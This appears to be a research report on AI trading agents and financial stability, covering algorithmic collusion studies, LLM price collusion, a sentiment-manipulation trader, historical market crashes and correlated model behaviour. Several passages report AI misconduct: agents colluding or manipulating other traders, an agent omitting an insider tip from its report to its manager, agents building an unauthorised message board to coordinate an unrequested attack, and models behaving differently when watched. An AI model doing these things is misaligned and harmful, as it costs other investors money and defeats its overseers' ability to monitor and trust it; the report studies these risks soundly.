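Trading programs can learn to collude by themselves. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which several reinforcement-learning programs knew an asset's true value and other traders' orders arrived at random. Each program kept a running estimate of how much each action earned. The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate, but they earned more than they would have in a competitive market. Hall (2024), in *Monsters in the deep?*, a speech for the Bank of England, noted that in some conditions their profits were almost as high as a full cartel's.

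When there were few random orders and prices only loosely followed the asset's value, the programs learned to punish one another much as in the example. A large price deviation set off aggressive trading, which reduced everyone's profits.

Punishment doesn't work when there are many random orders, because a trader can't tell whether a rival or chance moved the price. The programs still made high profits, this time because they shared a learning error. In the example above, suppose random buying lifts the price by another $3. An order for 4,000 shares then earns $12,000 less, and one for 3,000 earns $9,000 less. After this bad luck, a program may stop using the larger order for good, even though it was a good choice. Good luck doesn't have a lasting effect, because the program keeps using the order and its results average out. Profits from aggressive orders vary more, so the programs abandon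 them more often and all end up trading cautiously.

Reducing the number of random orders makes punishment more effective and the learning error smaller, so it could strengthen collusion that relies on punishment while weakening collusion that results from the error.

Dou and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept. All their programs used the same algorithm with identical settings, which makes collusion easier, though the researchers say collusion doesn't depend on this. A more advanced program could exploit the others' caution. The researchers expect firms to avoid using one, since rivals would upgrade too and everyone's profits would shrink. That seems doubtful, because the first firm to upgrade would profit until the others caught up.

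### Do language models collude?

Language models have colluded in simulations, but mostly as sellers setting prices rather than as traders with private information. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 agents quickly settled on prices above the competitive level, and small changes in the prompt's wording moved those prices up or down. In another study, automatically optimised prompts led agents to set prices near the monopoly level, and the strategy carried over to new markets.

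The test closest to a financial market was a simulated double auction, in which both buyers and sellers name prices. Sellers colluded much more when they could send each other messages. Oversight by a regulator reduced collusion, and pressure from an authority figure increased it.

None of this shows that language models collude through the mechanisms Dou and colleagues found. A language model's training data includes text about cartels and price wars, so it might cooperate from the start instead of learning to over many rounds.

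Agents may also find ways to communicate that nobody planned. *A Push Down the Mountain* (2026) describes a July 2026 evaluation in which agents with separate tasks set up an unauthorised message board through a shared file repository. They used it to coordinate an attack that nobody had asked for, and some abandoned their own tasks to join it. The tasks did not involve trading, but rival agents with access to shared files could do something similar.

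### Learning to manipulate

Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, studied a trader that could profit by influencing another trader. The first trader, a reinforcement-learning program, chose how many shares to buy or sell and picked a number from −1 to 1 that set the tone of a social media post about the stock. A small Llama model wrote the post. The second trader read a sample of recent posts about once a minute and bought or sold according to their overall mood. Both traded in a simulator that replayed five days of real orders for eight companies and one fund.

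The program's only instruction was to maximise its reward, and it had no information about what its actions meant. It made an average daily profit of about $803 when its posts reached the other trader, compared with $533 when it could only trade. Byrd concludes that it had learned to profit by choosing the tone of its posts to influence the other trader.

The 50% increase in profit is uncertain because profits varied so much. If the runs were independent, the $270 difference would be only about 1.4 standard errors. Profit also fell for two of the nine stocks. Comparing runs on the same stock and day could give a clearer answer.

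The source of the extra profit is unclear too. The trader that followed the posts lost only about $2.50 a day more than before, so most of the $270 must have come from the replayed orders, which couldn't react to what was happening. That trader couldn't learn to distrust the posts either. Byrd also tested the program on the same hour of data it had trained on. In an earlier test without the post-following trader, the program made over $500 on average in its training hour but only about $20 in a later half-hour.

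The experiment shows that a developer can create an opportunity for manipulation without ever mentioning it. The program only needed control over the tone of public posts and a reward for profit.

### From simulations to real markets

The insider-trading scenario puts an agent under pressure and gives it a profitable tip, which few real trading agents will receive. Small changes to a scenario can also have large effects. *A Push Down the Mountain* cites a study outside finance in which reversing the stated consequence of a task cut one model's mislabelling rate from 74.4% to 3.3%. Rates like the 35.4% above therefore can't predict how often agents would break the law at a trading firm.

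Real markets also have more competitors. If ten traders shared the opportunity in the example and together bought the same 6,000 shares, each would make $3,600. A trader who bought more than an equal portion while the others did not could make up to $10,890 that day. With only two traders, doing this would raise a trader's profit from $18,000 to at most $20,250. Collusion is therefore most plausible in small markets where a few firms have the best information.

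Reinforcement-learning programs also need many rounds under stable conditions to learn these strategies, and real markets keep changing. This objection is weaker for language models, because the GPT-4 pricing agents colluded quickly without extra training.

If a model knows it is being tested, the results could be biased in either direction. Breeden warned in June 2026 that models behave differently when people are watching them, which would make them look better behaved in tests than they are. But a model that recognises a simulation may treat it as fiction, where breaking the rules does no harm. Hall raises the related problem that an agent that has learned to profit from market turmoil might behave normally until a shock arrives, then make it worse.

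There is little evidence from live trading on whether profit-seeking agents break market rules without being told to. Dou and colleagues report that Gary Gensler, then head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, said that machines in high-frequency trading were already cooperating without human input. Hall said in 2024 that he was describing risks from possible future systems, not anything he was seeing in the market. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that in November 2026 he was still warning about what agents could do. Ren and colleagues found no study that recorded coordination between firms' agents in a live market. This lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because traders who collude only by watching prices leave no messages to find.

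### Intent, agreement and liability

Many market rules depend on what a trader meant to do. Byrd cites US regulators' definitions of spoofing as placing orders with the intent to cancel them before anyone can trade against them. In Byrd's earlier simulation, a reinforcement-learning trader discovered this tactic because it was profitable. Such a program has no recognisable intent, and its developer may have intended only to make money lawfully.

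Collusion raises a similar problem because competition law has traditionally looked for an agreement or communication between rivals, and the programs in the simulated market had neither. Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, asks how there can be secret agreements without agreements, or wrongdoing without intent. That is a reasonable objection to the word "collusion", but other investors still lose money to the informed traders and face less accurate prices.

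Insider trading is easier to deal with because the tip appears in the agent's inputs. A firm with good records can establish that the agent had the tip when it traded, even if the agent left it out of its report to the manager.

Hall argues that existing rules reach the people in charge, because regulators hold trading managers responsible for their algorithms' conduct. A manager who chooses a complex model over a simpler one also takes responsibility for any problems the extra complexity causes. Similarly, Ren and colleagues report that under February 2026 guidance from ESMA, the European markets supervisor, firms are fully responsible even for algorithms they buy from someone else.

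Making managers responsible for their programs works well when an agent has clearly broken a rule, since a firm can't blame its software. It is less helpful when the rule itself requires intent or an agreement. If two human traders may lawfully hold back after watching the price, making managers responsible doesn't make the same conduct by their programs illegal. Regulators would need a rule based on the conduct's effect on the market, or a requirement that firms test for such behaviour before using an agent. Breeden has said that trading agents may require new regulation (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*).

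Authorities might have a stronger case if competing firms bought their trading programs from the same supplier. Dou and colleagues compare this to a "hub-and-spoke" conspiracy, in which rivals coordinate through a shared supplier without dealing with one another directly. The supply contracts would give investigators agreements to examine, though buying the same software doesn't prove that the firms meant to collude.

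## How have automated traders disrupted markets before?

Automated traders disrupted markets several times before language models began to trade. In some cases, one firm sent unintended orders. In others, many firms followed rules that were each reasonable but together drove prices down. Most of the programs were far simpler than today's trading agents. Official inquiries have reconstructed several of the failures almost minute by minute.

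### Knight Capital's forgotten code

On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because of a faulty software update. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traces the problem back nine years.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The router once had a function called Power Peg, which counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counting step to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg, which now had no way to stop.

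In July 2012, Knight installed new code for handling certain retail orders. The code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting on each order) that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers when copying the new code, and nobody checked the work.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag switched on Power Peg. If a customer had ordered 1,000 shares, that server would buy 1,000 and then keep buying. The 212 customer orders led to trades in 397 million shares, or about 1.9 million shares per order. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and $3.15 billion of bets against another 74.

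Staff could have caught the error before the market opened. Between 8:01 and 9:30, Knight's systems sent them 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The unwanted positions built up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block orders. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, and this activated Power Peg there too.

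The failure also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, the price moved by over 10% while Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the failure. Knight had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks lost nearly $7.5 million by trading on leftover test data, but it fixed only the system involved. Knight paid a $12 million penalty for the 2012 failure, far less than its trading loss (SEC, 2013).

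### Citigroup's $444 billion order

On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares and typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for the dollar value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) explains why the trader didn't notice the mistake. The field the trader checked should have shown the number of units multiplied by their price. But a data feed had failed, so the software used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000, which is what the trader expected to see for a $58 million sale. A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, only 18 of which were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode all the warnings that could be overridden, then clicked "OK" on a confirmation that gave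 the order's value as about $196 billion.

| Control | Orders stopped | Value stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits on each order ($2 billion or 200 million shares) | 58 | $248 billion |
| Warnings that the trader could override | 0 | – |
| Rejections for missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic suspensions after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Alerts to monitoring staff | 0 | – |

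That left nothing to stop 42 orders worth about $25 billion. Citigroup avoided a much larger loss because its execution algorithm was spreading the sales over the day. At 9:07, the trader saw that the desk's risk figures were wrong and cancelled the order three minutes later. By then, the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares in 14 minutes, less than 1% of the $189 billion it had received. An index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

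A fixed limit on the total value of a basket of shares would have blocked the whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but the London desk had none. Another control, which suspended trading in a stock if its price had moved 15% since the order arrived, stopped only eight orders. Citigroup had raised this threshold from 5% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and hadn't reviewed it since.

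Human monitoring was even less effective. The team that usually watched these orders had handed over to another desk six minutes before the mistake. That desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and didn't escalate them, even while it was calling colleagues to ask why the market was falling. A third team emailed the desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million, and the PRA, the UK's banking supervisor, fined it another £33.9 million (*Final Notice*, 2024).

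### How a price fall can feed itself

Limits at each firm may not prevent a crash involving many firms, because every system may be working as its owner intended. Suppose some investors have a rule to sell when prices fall, and together they sell $3 billion of shares for every 1% drop. If each $1 billion of sales pushes the price down by 0.2%, a 1% fall leads to a further fall of 0.6%.

Now bad news lowers prices by 2%. The rule triggers sales that take off another 1.2%, which trigger sales that take off 0.72%, and so on. Each round is smaller than the one before, and the total approaches:

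first fall / (1 − k) = 2% / 0.4 = 5%

If some buyers leave and each $1 billion of sales lowers the price by 0.4% instead, k is 1.2 and each round is larger than the last. The table gives the falls as percentages of the starting price.

| Round | Fall when k = 0.6 | Total so far | Fall when k = 1.2 | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 3.2% | 2.4% | 4.4% |
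| 3 | 0.7% | 3.9% | 2.9% | 7.3% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 4.4% | 3.5% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 4.6% | 4.1% | 14.9% |

The sellers follow the same rule in both cases. The loop dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1, and k depends as much on the number of buyers as on the sellers. A growing loop ends when the sellers have nothing left to sell, when low prices attract new buyers, or when an exchange pauses trading.

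### Portfolio insurance in 1987

On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of large US companies fell by 22.6%, its largest one-day percentage fall. Many pension funds were using portfolio insurance, a strategy that limits losses by selling more shares or stock index futures as prices fall. A formula decided how much to sell, but brokers still traded the futures in person.

A presidential task force under Nicholas Brady estimated in 1988 that this strategy covered $60 billion to $90 billion of shares. A typical formula called for selling at least 20% of a portfolio after a 10% fall in prices, which meant at least $12 billion of sales even on the lower estimate. The market fell by about 10% in the three days before the weekend, but portfolio insurers sold less than $4 billion. They therefore began Monday with a large backlog, and other traders could guess that more sales were coming.

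Kyle and Obizhaeva (2012), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, tested whether portfolio insurance sales were large enough to matter in the 1987 crash. They found that prices fell about as much as a general model of the price impact of large sales predicted. This makes portfolio insurance a plausible main cause, although the match in size doesn't rule out other reasons for selling that day.

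The speed of selling also seems to matter. Prices temporarily fell further than the model predicted in two flash crashes, one three days after the 1987 crash and the other in 2010. In the 1929 crash, long before computers could trade, prices fell less than predicted. Kyle and Obizhaeva suggest that slower selling helped stabilise prices in 1929, but markets were also less connected then, which may have made them more resilient.

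### The quantitative funds of August 2007

A feedback loop can do serious damage even when the market as a whole does not fall. Quantitative market-neutral funds use computer models to choose shares to buy and an equal value of shares to bet against, so a general rise or fall has little effect on them. In the week of 6 August 2007, several of these funds had record losses, although the S&P 500 rose slightly.

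Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy that bought recent losers and bet against recent winners. It lost 6.9% in three days, about 7.6 times the standard deviation of its three-day returns in 2006. The next day it gained 5.9%. Real funds with similar strategies often used heavy leverage, which multiplied their losses. A fund that closed its positions on the third day missed the recovery.

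Khandani and Lo suggest that a large fund had to raise cash quickly, perhaps because its lenders demanded more collateral, so it sold the shares it owned and bought back the ones it had bet against. Other funds held similar portfolios, so they lost money on both kinds of position. Some then had to reduce their positions, which moved prices further in the same direction.

In a follow-up with the same title, Khandani and Lo (2011) used transaction data to estimate when this happened. Their simulations pointed to a brief round of forced trading from 10:45 to 11:30 on 1 August, and a longer one from the market's opening until 13:00 on 6 August. From 8 August, firms that usually stand ready to buy and sell temporarily committed less money, which would have increased k.

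This is an inference from simulations and price patterns, not from the funds' own records. The sudden rebound supports it, since shares that had fallen because of bad news about the companies would have had little reason to recover together. The funds didn't need to share software or copy one another's trades, because similar strategies and borrowed money were enough.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

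On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow plunged to nearly 1,000 points below its previous close, then recovered most of the drop within about 20 minutes. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints the summary of the report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets.

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500. Investors were already worried about Greece's debts. By 14:30, the value of waiting orders to buy E-minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion early in the day to $2.65 billion. If a sale's effect on the price is inversely proportional to the value of those orders, a sale of a given size now moved the price more than twice as far as it had early in the day.

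At 14:32, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. The buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very often but hold only small positions.

| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14:32 | The fund's program starts selling. |
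| 14:41–14:44 | High-frequency traders, who have accumulated about 3,300 contracts, sell about 2,000 of them. The price falls by about 3%. |
| 14:45:13–14:45:27 | High-frequency traders account for almost half the volume, with over 27,000 contracts, but add only about 200 to their holdings. The price falls another 1.7%. |
| 14:45:28 | Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. The exchange pauses E-mini trading for five seconds. |
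| 14:45:33 | Trading resumes. The price stabilises and then begins to recover. |
| About 14:51 | The fund's program finishes selling. |
| About 15:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices. |

The regulators called the rapid passing of contracts between fast traders a "hot-potato" effect. It made the fund's selling rule dangerous because the rule tied sales to trading volume. If 20,000 contracts traded in one minute, the program would sell 1,800 in the next. If fast traders then passed the same contracts back and forth until volume reached 60,000, the program would sell 5,400, even though no more investors wanted to own them. For an earlier sale, the same fund had combined manual trading with algorithms that also considered price and time. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours that time, compared with 20 minutes on 6 May.

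Many individual shares had their worst falls after E-minis began to recover. Trading firms had programmed their systems to pause after a sharp price move, and staff then had to decide whether to resume. They worried that the prices were errors, that exchanges might later cancel some trades, or that there had been a disaster they hadn't heard about. Some firms offered worse prices and others withdrew completely.

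Each firm's pause was a sensible precaution, but so many firms paused at once that almost nobody was left to buy. Sell orders were then filled at stub quotes, placeholder prices that firms post far from the market to satisfy a duty to quote. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those at 14:40.

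### What caused the flash crash?

The official report treats the fund's order as the trigger, but the order's size can't be the whole explanation. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 14:45, and it sold most of the other 40,000 while prices were rising, after buyers had returned and the market could absorb the sales.

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined whether high-frequency traders behaved unusually during the crash. They used records of every E-mini trade over four days, from more than 15,000 accounts, and identified 16 high-frequency traders by their trading patterns. They then measured how these traders' holdings changed with the price from second to second, and found the same relationship during the crash as on the previous three days.

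These traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, so they were unlikely to absorb an order for 75,000. Their normal behavior could still have done harm, because selling 2,000 contracts into a falling market can be damaging when there are few buyers, even if it would be harmless with plenty. In an earlier draft, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that high-frequency traders hadn't triggered the crash but had made it worse. Slower market makers, by contrast, kept the contracts they had bought until after the pause.

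Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, emphasize a breakdown in arbitrage between markets. When E-minis are cheap relative to a fund that holds the same shares, arbitrage traders normally buy E-minis and sell the fund. This lets a seller of E-minis benefit from buyers in the stock market. If the arbitrage stops, the seller has to rely on buyers in the futures market alone. An article in INSEAD Knowledge reports that the stocks whose prices first diverged between exchanges were also the first to crash. The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive, and arbitrage firms told regulators that they were still buying E-minis and selling shares as prices fell.

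A fourth explanation involves Navinder Sarao, a trader in London who was spoofing the E-mini market that day. His program kept several very large sell orders a few price steps above the market and moved them whenever the price came close, to give a false impression of supply. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), these orders made up 20% to 29% of all visible sell orders. Sarao admitted contributing to the imbalance between sell and buy orders, and pleaded guilty to spoofing in a separate criminal case.

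Sarao's orders probably didn't cause the crash on their own. He cancelled them at 14:40 New York time, just before the steepest fall, and cancelling them should have eased the apparent pressure to sell. He also tried to manipulate the price tens of thousands of times over five years without setting off another crash like this one. In a third paper titled *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) checked whether orders as far from the market price as his usually affect later prices, and found little or no relationship. They thought the fund's sale and the day's nervous market were enough to explain the crash, but they couldn't rule out that some programs reacted to Sarao's orders and stopped trading.

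Aldrich and colleagues also question whether the five-second pause ended the crash. Reports of trades in the largest S&P 500 fund had been arriving increasingly late, some by as much as 90 seconds. Shortly after the pause, the data feed began to mark these reports as delayed, which may have reassured traders that the strange prices were out of date. The regulators doubted that data delays were the main cause of the crash. Nobody can separate the effect of the pause from that of the corrected data because there is only one event to study.

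The best-supported explanation is that a very large sale, executed too fast and without regard to price, hit a market already short of buyers. It is less certain why so many of the remaining buyers left.

### Forced selling in October 2025

Flash crashes have continued, sometimes because of false information. INSEAD Knowledge mentions one in 2013, after hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House.

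The rules of cryptocurrency markets create a feedback loop. When prices fall, each liquidation forces a sale, which pushes the price closer to the level at which the exchange liquidates the next trader. On 10 October 2025, President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods, and bitcoin fell by more than 10%. CoinGlass, a company that collects data from exchanges, counted over $19 billion of liquidations within 24 hours, the most it had ever recorded.

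That figure is the size of the positions, not the traders' losses. At 10× leverage, traders would have put up about $1.9 billion of their own money to hold $19 billion of positions. The exchanges' fixed rules are enough to explain the cascade, so it isn't evidence that AI agents destabilised the market.

### Benefits on ordinary days

Automated trading usually seems to make markets cheaper to use by narrowing the spread, the gap between the best prices at which someone can buy and sell. If a share costs $10.04 to buy and sells for $10.00, buying and immediately selling 1,000 shares loses $40. Halving the spread saves $20.

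*Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) studied what happened when the New York Stock Exchange began updating its quotes automatically in 2003, which made algorithmic trading easier. Spreads narrowed as a result, especially for large companies. The evidence is fairly strong because the exchange introduced the change for some shares before others, so the researchers could compare shares that had switched with those that had not.

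Algorithms also help prices reflect new information. *High-Frequency Trading and Price Discovery* (Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan, 2014) found that fast traders tended to buy before lasting price rises and sell before lasting falls, while trading against temporary pricing errors. This held on both average and volatile days.

High-frequency traders make some of their profit at the expense of slower traders. Kirilenko and colleagues found that in the three days before the flash crash, prices tended to rise in the second after high-frequency traders bought. This is consistent with their buying from people who hadn't yet updated their prices. Slower market makers may respond by offering worse prices to everyone.

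Average spreads are also a poor guide to rare crashes. Nobody had a duty to keep quoting prices for the E-mini in 2010, and buyers could leave when others most needed them. If automation saved a fund 0.02% on $1 million of share trades every day, the fund would save $50,000 over 250 trading days. It would lose the same amount by selling $1 million of shares once at 5% below their normal price.

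## Do agents built on similar models trade alike, and does that destabilise prices?

The funds that lost money together in August 2007 had similar portfolios but didn't share software. Trading agents may have much more in common. Wang and Saxena (2026) point out in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* that developers copy a few published designs, which use the same models and news feeds. Agents built this way often trade alike, in experiments and in one real-money market. Their agreement can make prices more accurate when the agents are right and much less accurate when they are wrong. No one yet knows how large the effect would be in a major market.

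### Why adding more agents may not help

Suppose N agents each misjudge the value of a share. One agent's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two agents have correlation ρ. The variance of the total error is the sum of N individual variances and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ² each. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average error:

(Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²) / N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

As N grows, the first term shrinks towards zero because the agents' separate mistakes cancel out. The second term doesn't depend on N, so adding more agents can't bring the total below it.

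In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) estimated a variance σ² of 0.021 and a floor of 0.010 for seven language models, which implies a correlation of about 0.48.

| Number of agents | Variance if errors were independent | Variance with a correlation of 0.48 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 0.0021 | 0.0111 |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 0.0101 |
| 1,000 | 0.00002 | 0.0100 |

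Adding more agents can remove only about half the variance in their average error, so the typical size of that error falls by at most 31%. At this correlation, the average of a very large number of agents is about as accurate as the average of two independent ones.

### Do more capable models agree more?

To get these estimates, Ross and colleagues gave each model 64 trading scenarios that varied in the gap between the price and the share's value, the recent trend, the volatility and analysts' views. They averaged each model's five answers to each scenario, then used a regression to remove the part of each model's trades that the price gap explained. They then correlated the remaining parts for every pair of models.

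Pairs of more capable models had higher correlations. A pair's average capability explained 47% of the differences in correlation between pairs when measured by chatbot ratings, and 58% when measured by a test of knowledge and reasoning. Whether two models came from the same company made no detectable difference.

These figures are weaker evidence than they appear. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, and each model appears in six pairs, so one unusual model can change much of the pattern. The models were also small or mid-size, and the most capable was Claude Sonnet 4.6.

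The leftover part of a trade isn't necessarily an error either, as Ross and colleagues acknowledge. If analysts are pessimistic, several models may sensibly buy less, which makes their trades correlated. The trades of a weak model that misreads the scenario will look independent. Correlation could therefore rise with capability because better models interpret the same information correctly. Averaging five answers removes some randomness, so single decisions are probably less correlated than these averages.

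### When agreement helps and when it hurts

Ross and colleagues next simulated a market in one asset, whose true value started at 100, jumped to 120 and later fell to 90. Agents saw a noisy estimate of this value and traded alongside random traders. The agents in each market all ran on the same model. The price moved in proportion to the difference between buy and sell orders.

For all three models tested, prices followed the true value more closely as agents replaced random traders. In markets with only agents, the average gap between price and value was 1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini's gap was smallest because it placed the largest orders when it detected a difference between price and value. Sonnet was the most capable model on general tests but traded most cautiously.

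The researchers then added eight comments to every agent's prompt in every round, all claiming that the value estimate was 25% to 30% too high. Suppose the true value has just risen to 120 while the price is still 100. An agent that trusts its estimate buys, but one that thinks 120 is 25% too high calculates a value of 96 and sells, which keeps the price away from 120.

When only agents traded, the average gap was five to seven times as large as when only random traders did. Only 42% of Sonnet's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 68% of Gemini's pushed the price towards the true value, compared with all of their orders when the comments were harmless.

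This is good evidence that a shared false belief can turn agents from a stabilising force into a destabilising one, but weaker evidence of how large the effect would be in a real market. The comments told agents throughout to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly measures whether models obey text in their prompts. Ross and colleagues ran each condition with only three seeds, compared with five in the earlier simulation, and didn't test people with the same comments.

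The simulated market also had no informed traders to trade against the agents. In a real market, someone who knew that the asset was worth 120 could buy it from them at 96, which would raise the price. But such traders need enough money and must be willing to buy while everyone else is selling, and in the flash crash of 2010 too few buyers stayed in the market.

### Copies of one model

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested markets in which copies of Llama 3.1 8B traded on the answers to two-choice questions. In markets of ten copies, the agents' errors had a correlation of 0.70, which made them equivalent to only about 1.4 independent agents. The market's favourite answer was right 68% of the time, compared with 70% for a single copy alone. Markets with 40 copies did no better.

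In a comparison of four model families, agents built on different models were less correlated (0.40) than copies of one model (0.68). At a correlation of 0.40, ten agents are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Giving copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, also reduced their correlation, from 0.60 to 0.44.

Some of the similarity comes from preference training, which teaches a model to give the kinds of answers that people like. Begin and colleagues compared a small and a large Tulu 3 model before and after this stage. The correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the large one. This is strong evidence that preference training caused the increase, because the two versions of each model otherwise had the same training.

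The levels themselves may not carry over to trading. The questions came from a test of common misconceptions, which probably makes shared errors more likely, and most of the models were small and old by 2026 standards.

Using models from different providers doesn't remove every source of similarity. In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, agents started with identical amounts of cash and shares, so they reached their limits at about the same time whichever model they used. A shared news feed or a common rule in the operating layer could also make agents act alike.

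Different models can also trade very differently on the same prompt and data, as the first Alpha Arena showed.

### A rush into one token

The best live example of crowding comes from DX Terminal Pro, where every agent used the same Qwen model and prompt template. Barton and colleagues report that on 1 March 2026, 1,544 of 3,454 active agents bought a token called FEET within one hour. Purchases peaked at 441 in one minute. Each agent woke about every five minutes, so roughly 690 would have woken in that minute, and almost two-thirds of them bought.

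This is compatible with the replay experiment, in which Qwen models often changed their choice when they saw the same scenario again. Random variation in individual choices averages out across many agents, but a shared preference still affects the total. Suppose each of 3,454 agents independently has a 30% chance of choosing a particular token. Nobody can predict what one agent will do, but the number choosing that token will almost certainly be between 950 and 1,120.

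The agents' portfolios also grew more alike. Barton and colleagues measured the overlap between two portfolios as the number of tokens in both divided by the number in at least one. The average overlap rose from 0.304 to 0.473 over the event.

The event regularly removed the weakest token, which may explain part of this increase regardless of the agents' preferences. If every agent held five tokens chosen at random, the expected overlap would be about 0.28 with 12 tokens available and about 0.47 with eight. A fairer measure would compare each day's overlap with the overlap expected from random choices among that day's tokens.

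Barton and colleagues also counted 3,878 "sell cascades", in which at least ten accounts sold within ten minutes. That is a low threshold for a fleet that made about 300,000 transactions in three weeks, or about 100 every ten minutes. They also found that 93% of trades took place in five-minute periods that had both buyers and sellers, but this is weak evidence of disagreement in such a busy market.

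The rush into FEET is therefore the clearest sign of correlated behaviour, but the records don't show what caused it. The agents may have shared a preference, followed the rising price or responded to the same display. People also rush into memecoins, and this market had no human traders to compare the agents with.

### Agents can trade alike without herding

Experiments at the US Federal Reserve seem to suggest the opposite. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2026) tested whether language models herd, meaning they ignore their own information and follow the crowd. They repeated a 2009 experiment on 32 finance professionals, replacing the professionals with four models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon.

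An asset was worth either 0 or 100, and its price started at 50. Each trader could see earlier trades and received a private signal that was right 70% of the time. Before learning the signal, traders said what they would do if it were good and if it were bad. The table shows how often they planned to buy on a good signal and sell on a bad one.

| Condition | Human professionals | Language models |
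|---|---|---|
| The price-setter knows that traders have information | 46% | 61% |
| The price-setter doubts that traders have information | 51% | 97% |

The models never herded in either condition, but Hansen and Lee estimate that herding made up only about 5% to 6% of the human decisions. Much of the gap in the table came from people who chose not to trade, or who traded on only one of the two signals. The models also varied, from 37% to 98% in the first condition.

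Acting independently sometimes led the models to worse decisions. In one round, the price had reached 62 after four purchases and one sale. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned that a bad signal made the asset worth 30, so it would sell. It ignored the earlier trades, which probably came from other informed traders. Given those trades, the expected value was 83 even with a bad signal, so buying was the better choice.

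When Hansen and Lee used a prompt that explained when following the crowd would be profitable, the models herded in 47% of decisions in the second condition. Their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. Agents that firms tune for profit may therefore herd more. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) also argues that groups of models can herd.

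Agents that rarely herd can still make highly correlated trades, because they can reach the same decision separately. In the Federal Reserve experiment, each signal was a separate random draw, so traders who trusted their own signals often disagreed. In a real market, an agent's own signal may be a model's reading of a public headline. If 1,000 agents use the same model to read that headline, they may all buy without looking at anyone else's trades.

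Suppose 101 agents each have a 70% chance of reading the news correctly. If their errors are independent, the majority will almost never be wrong, but if they all rely on one shared reading, all 101 will be wrong 30% of the time. Hansen and Lee note this risk, since using AI to interpret information could make traders' signals more alike.

One of their variations shows how this can happen. They used red for a good signal and green for a bad one, and explained this in the instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still bought on every bad signal and sold on every good one. Its copies all made the same mistake without following the crowd. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected.

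### Other simulated markets

In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez Lira built a simulated stock market for language-model agents, partly to test whether the agents could stand in for people in experiments. If they can, researchers could study a market crash without risking anyone's money. Otherwise, researchers may learn from a simulation how a market of agents would differ from a human one.

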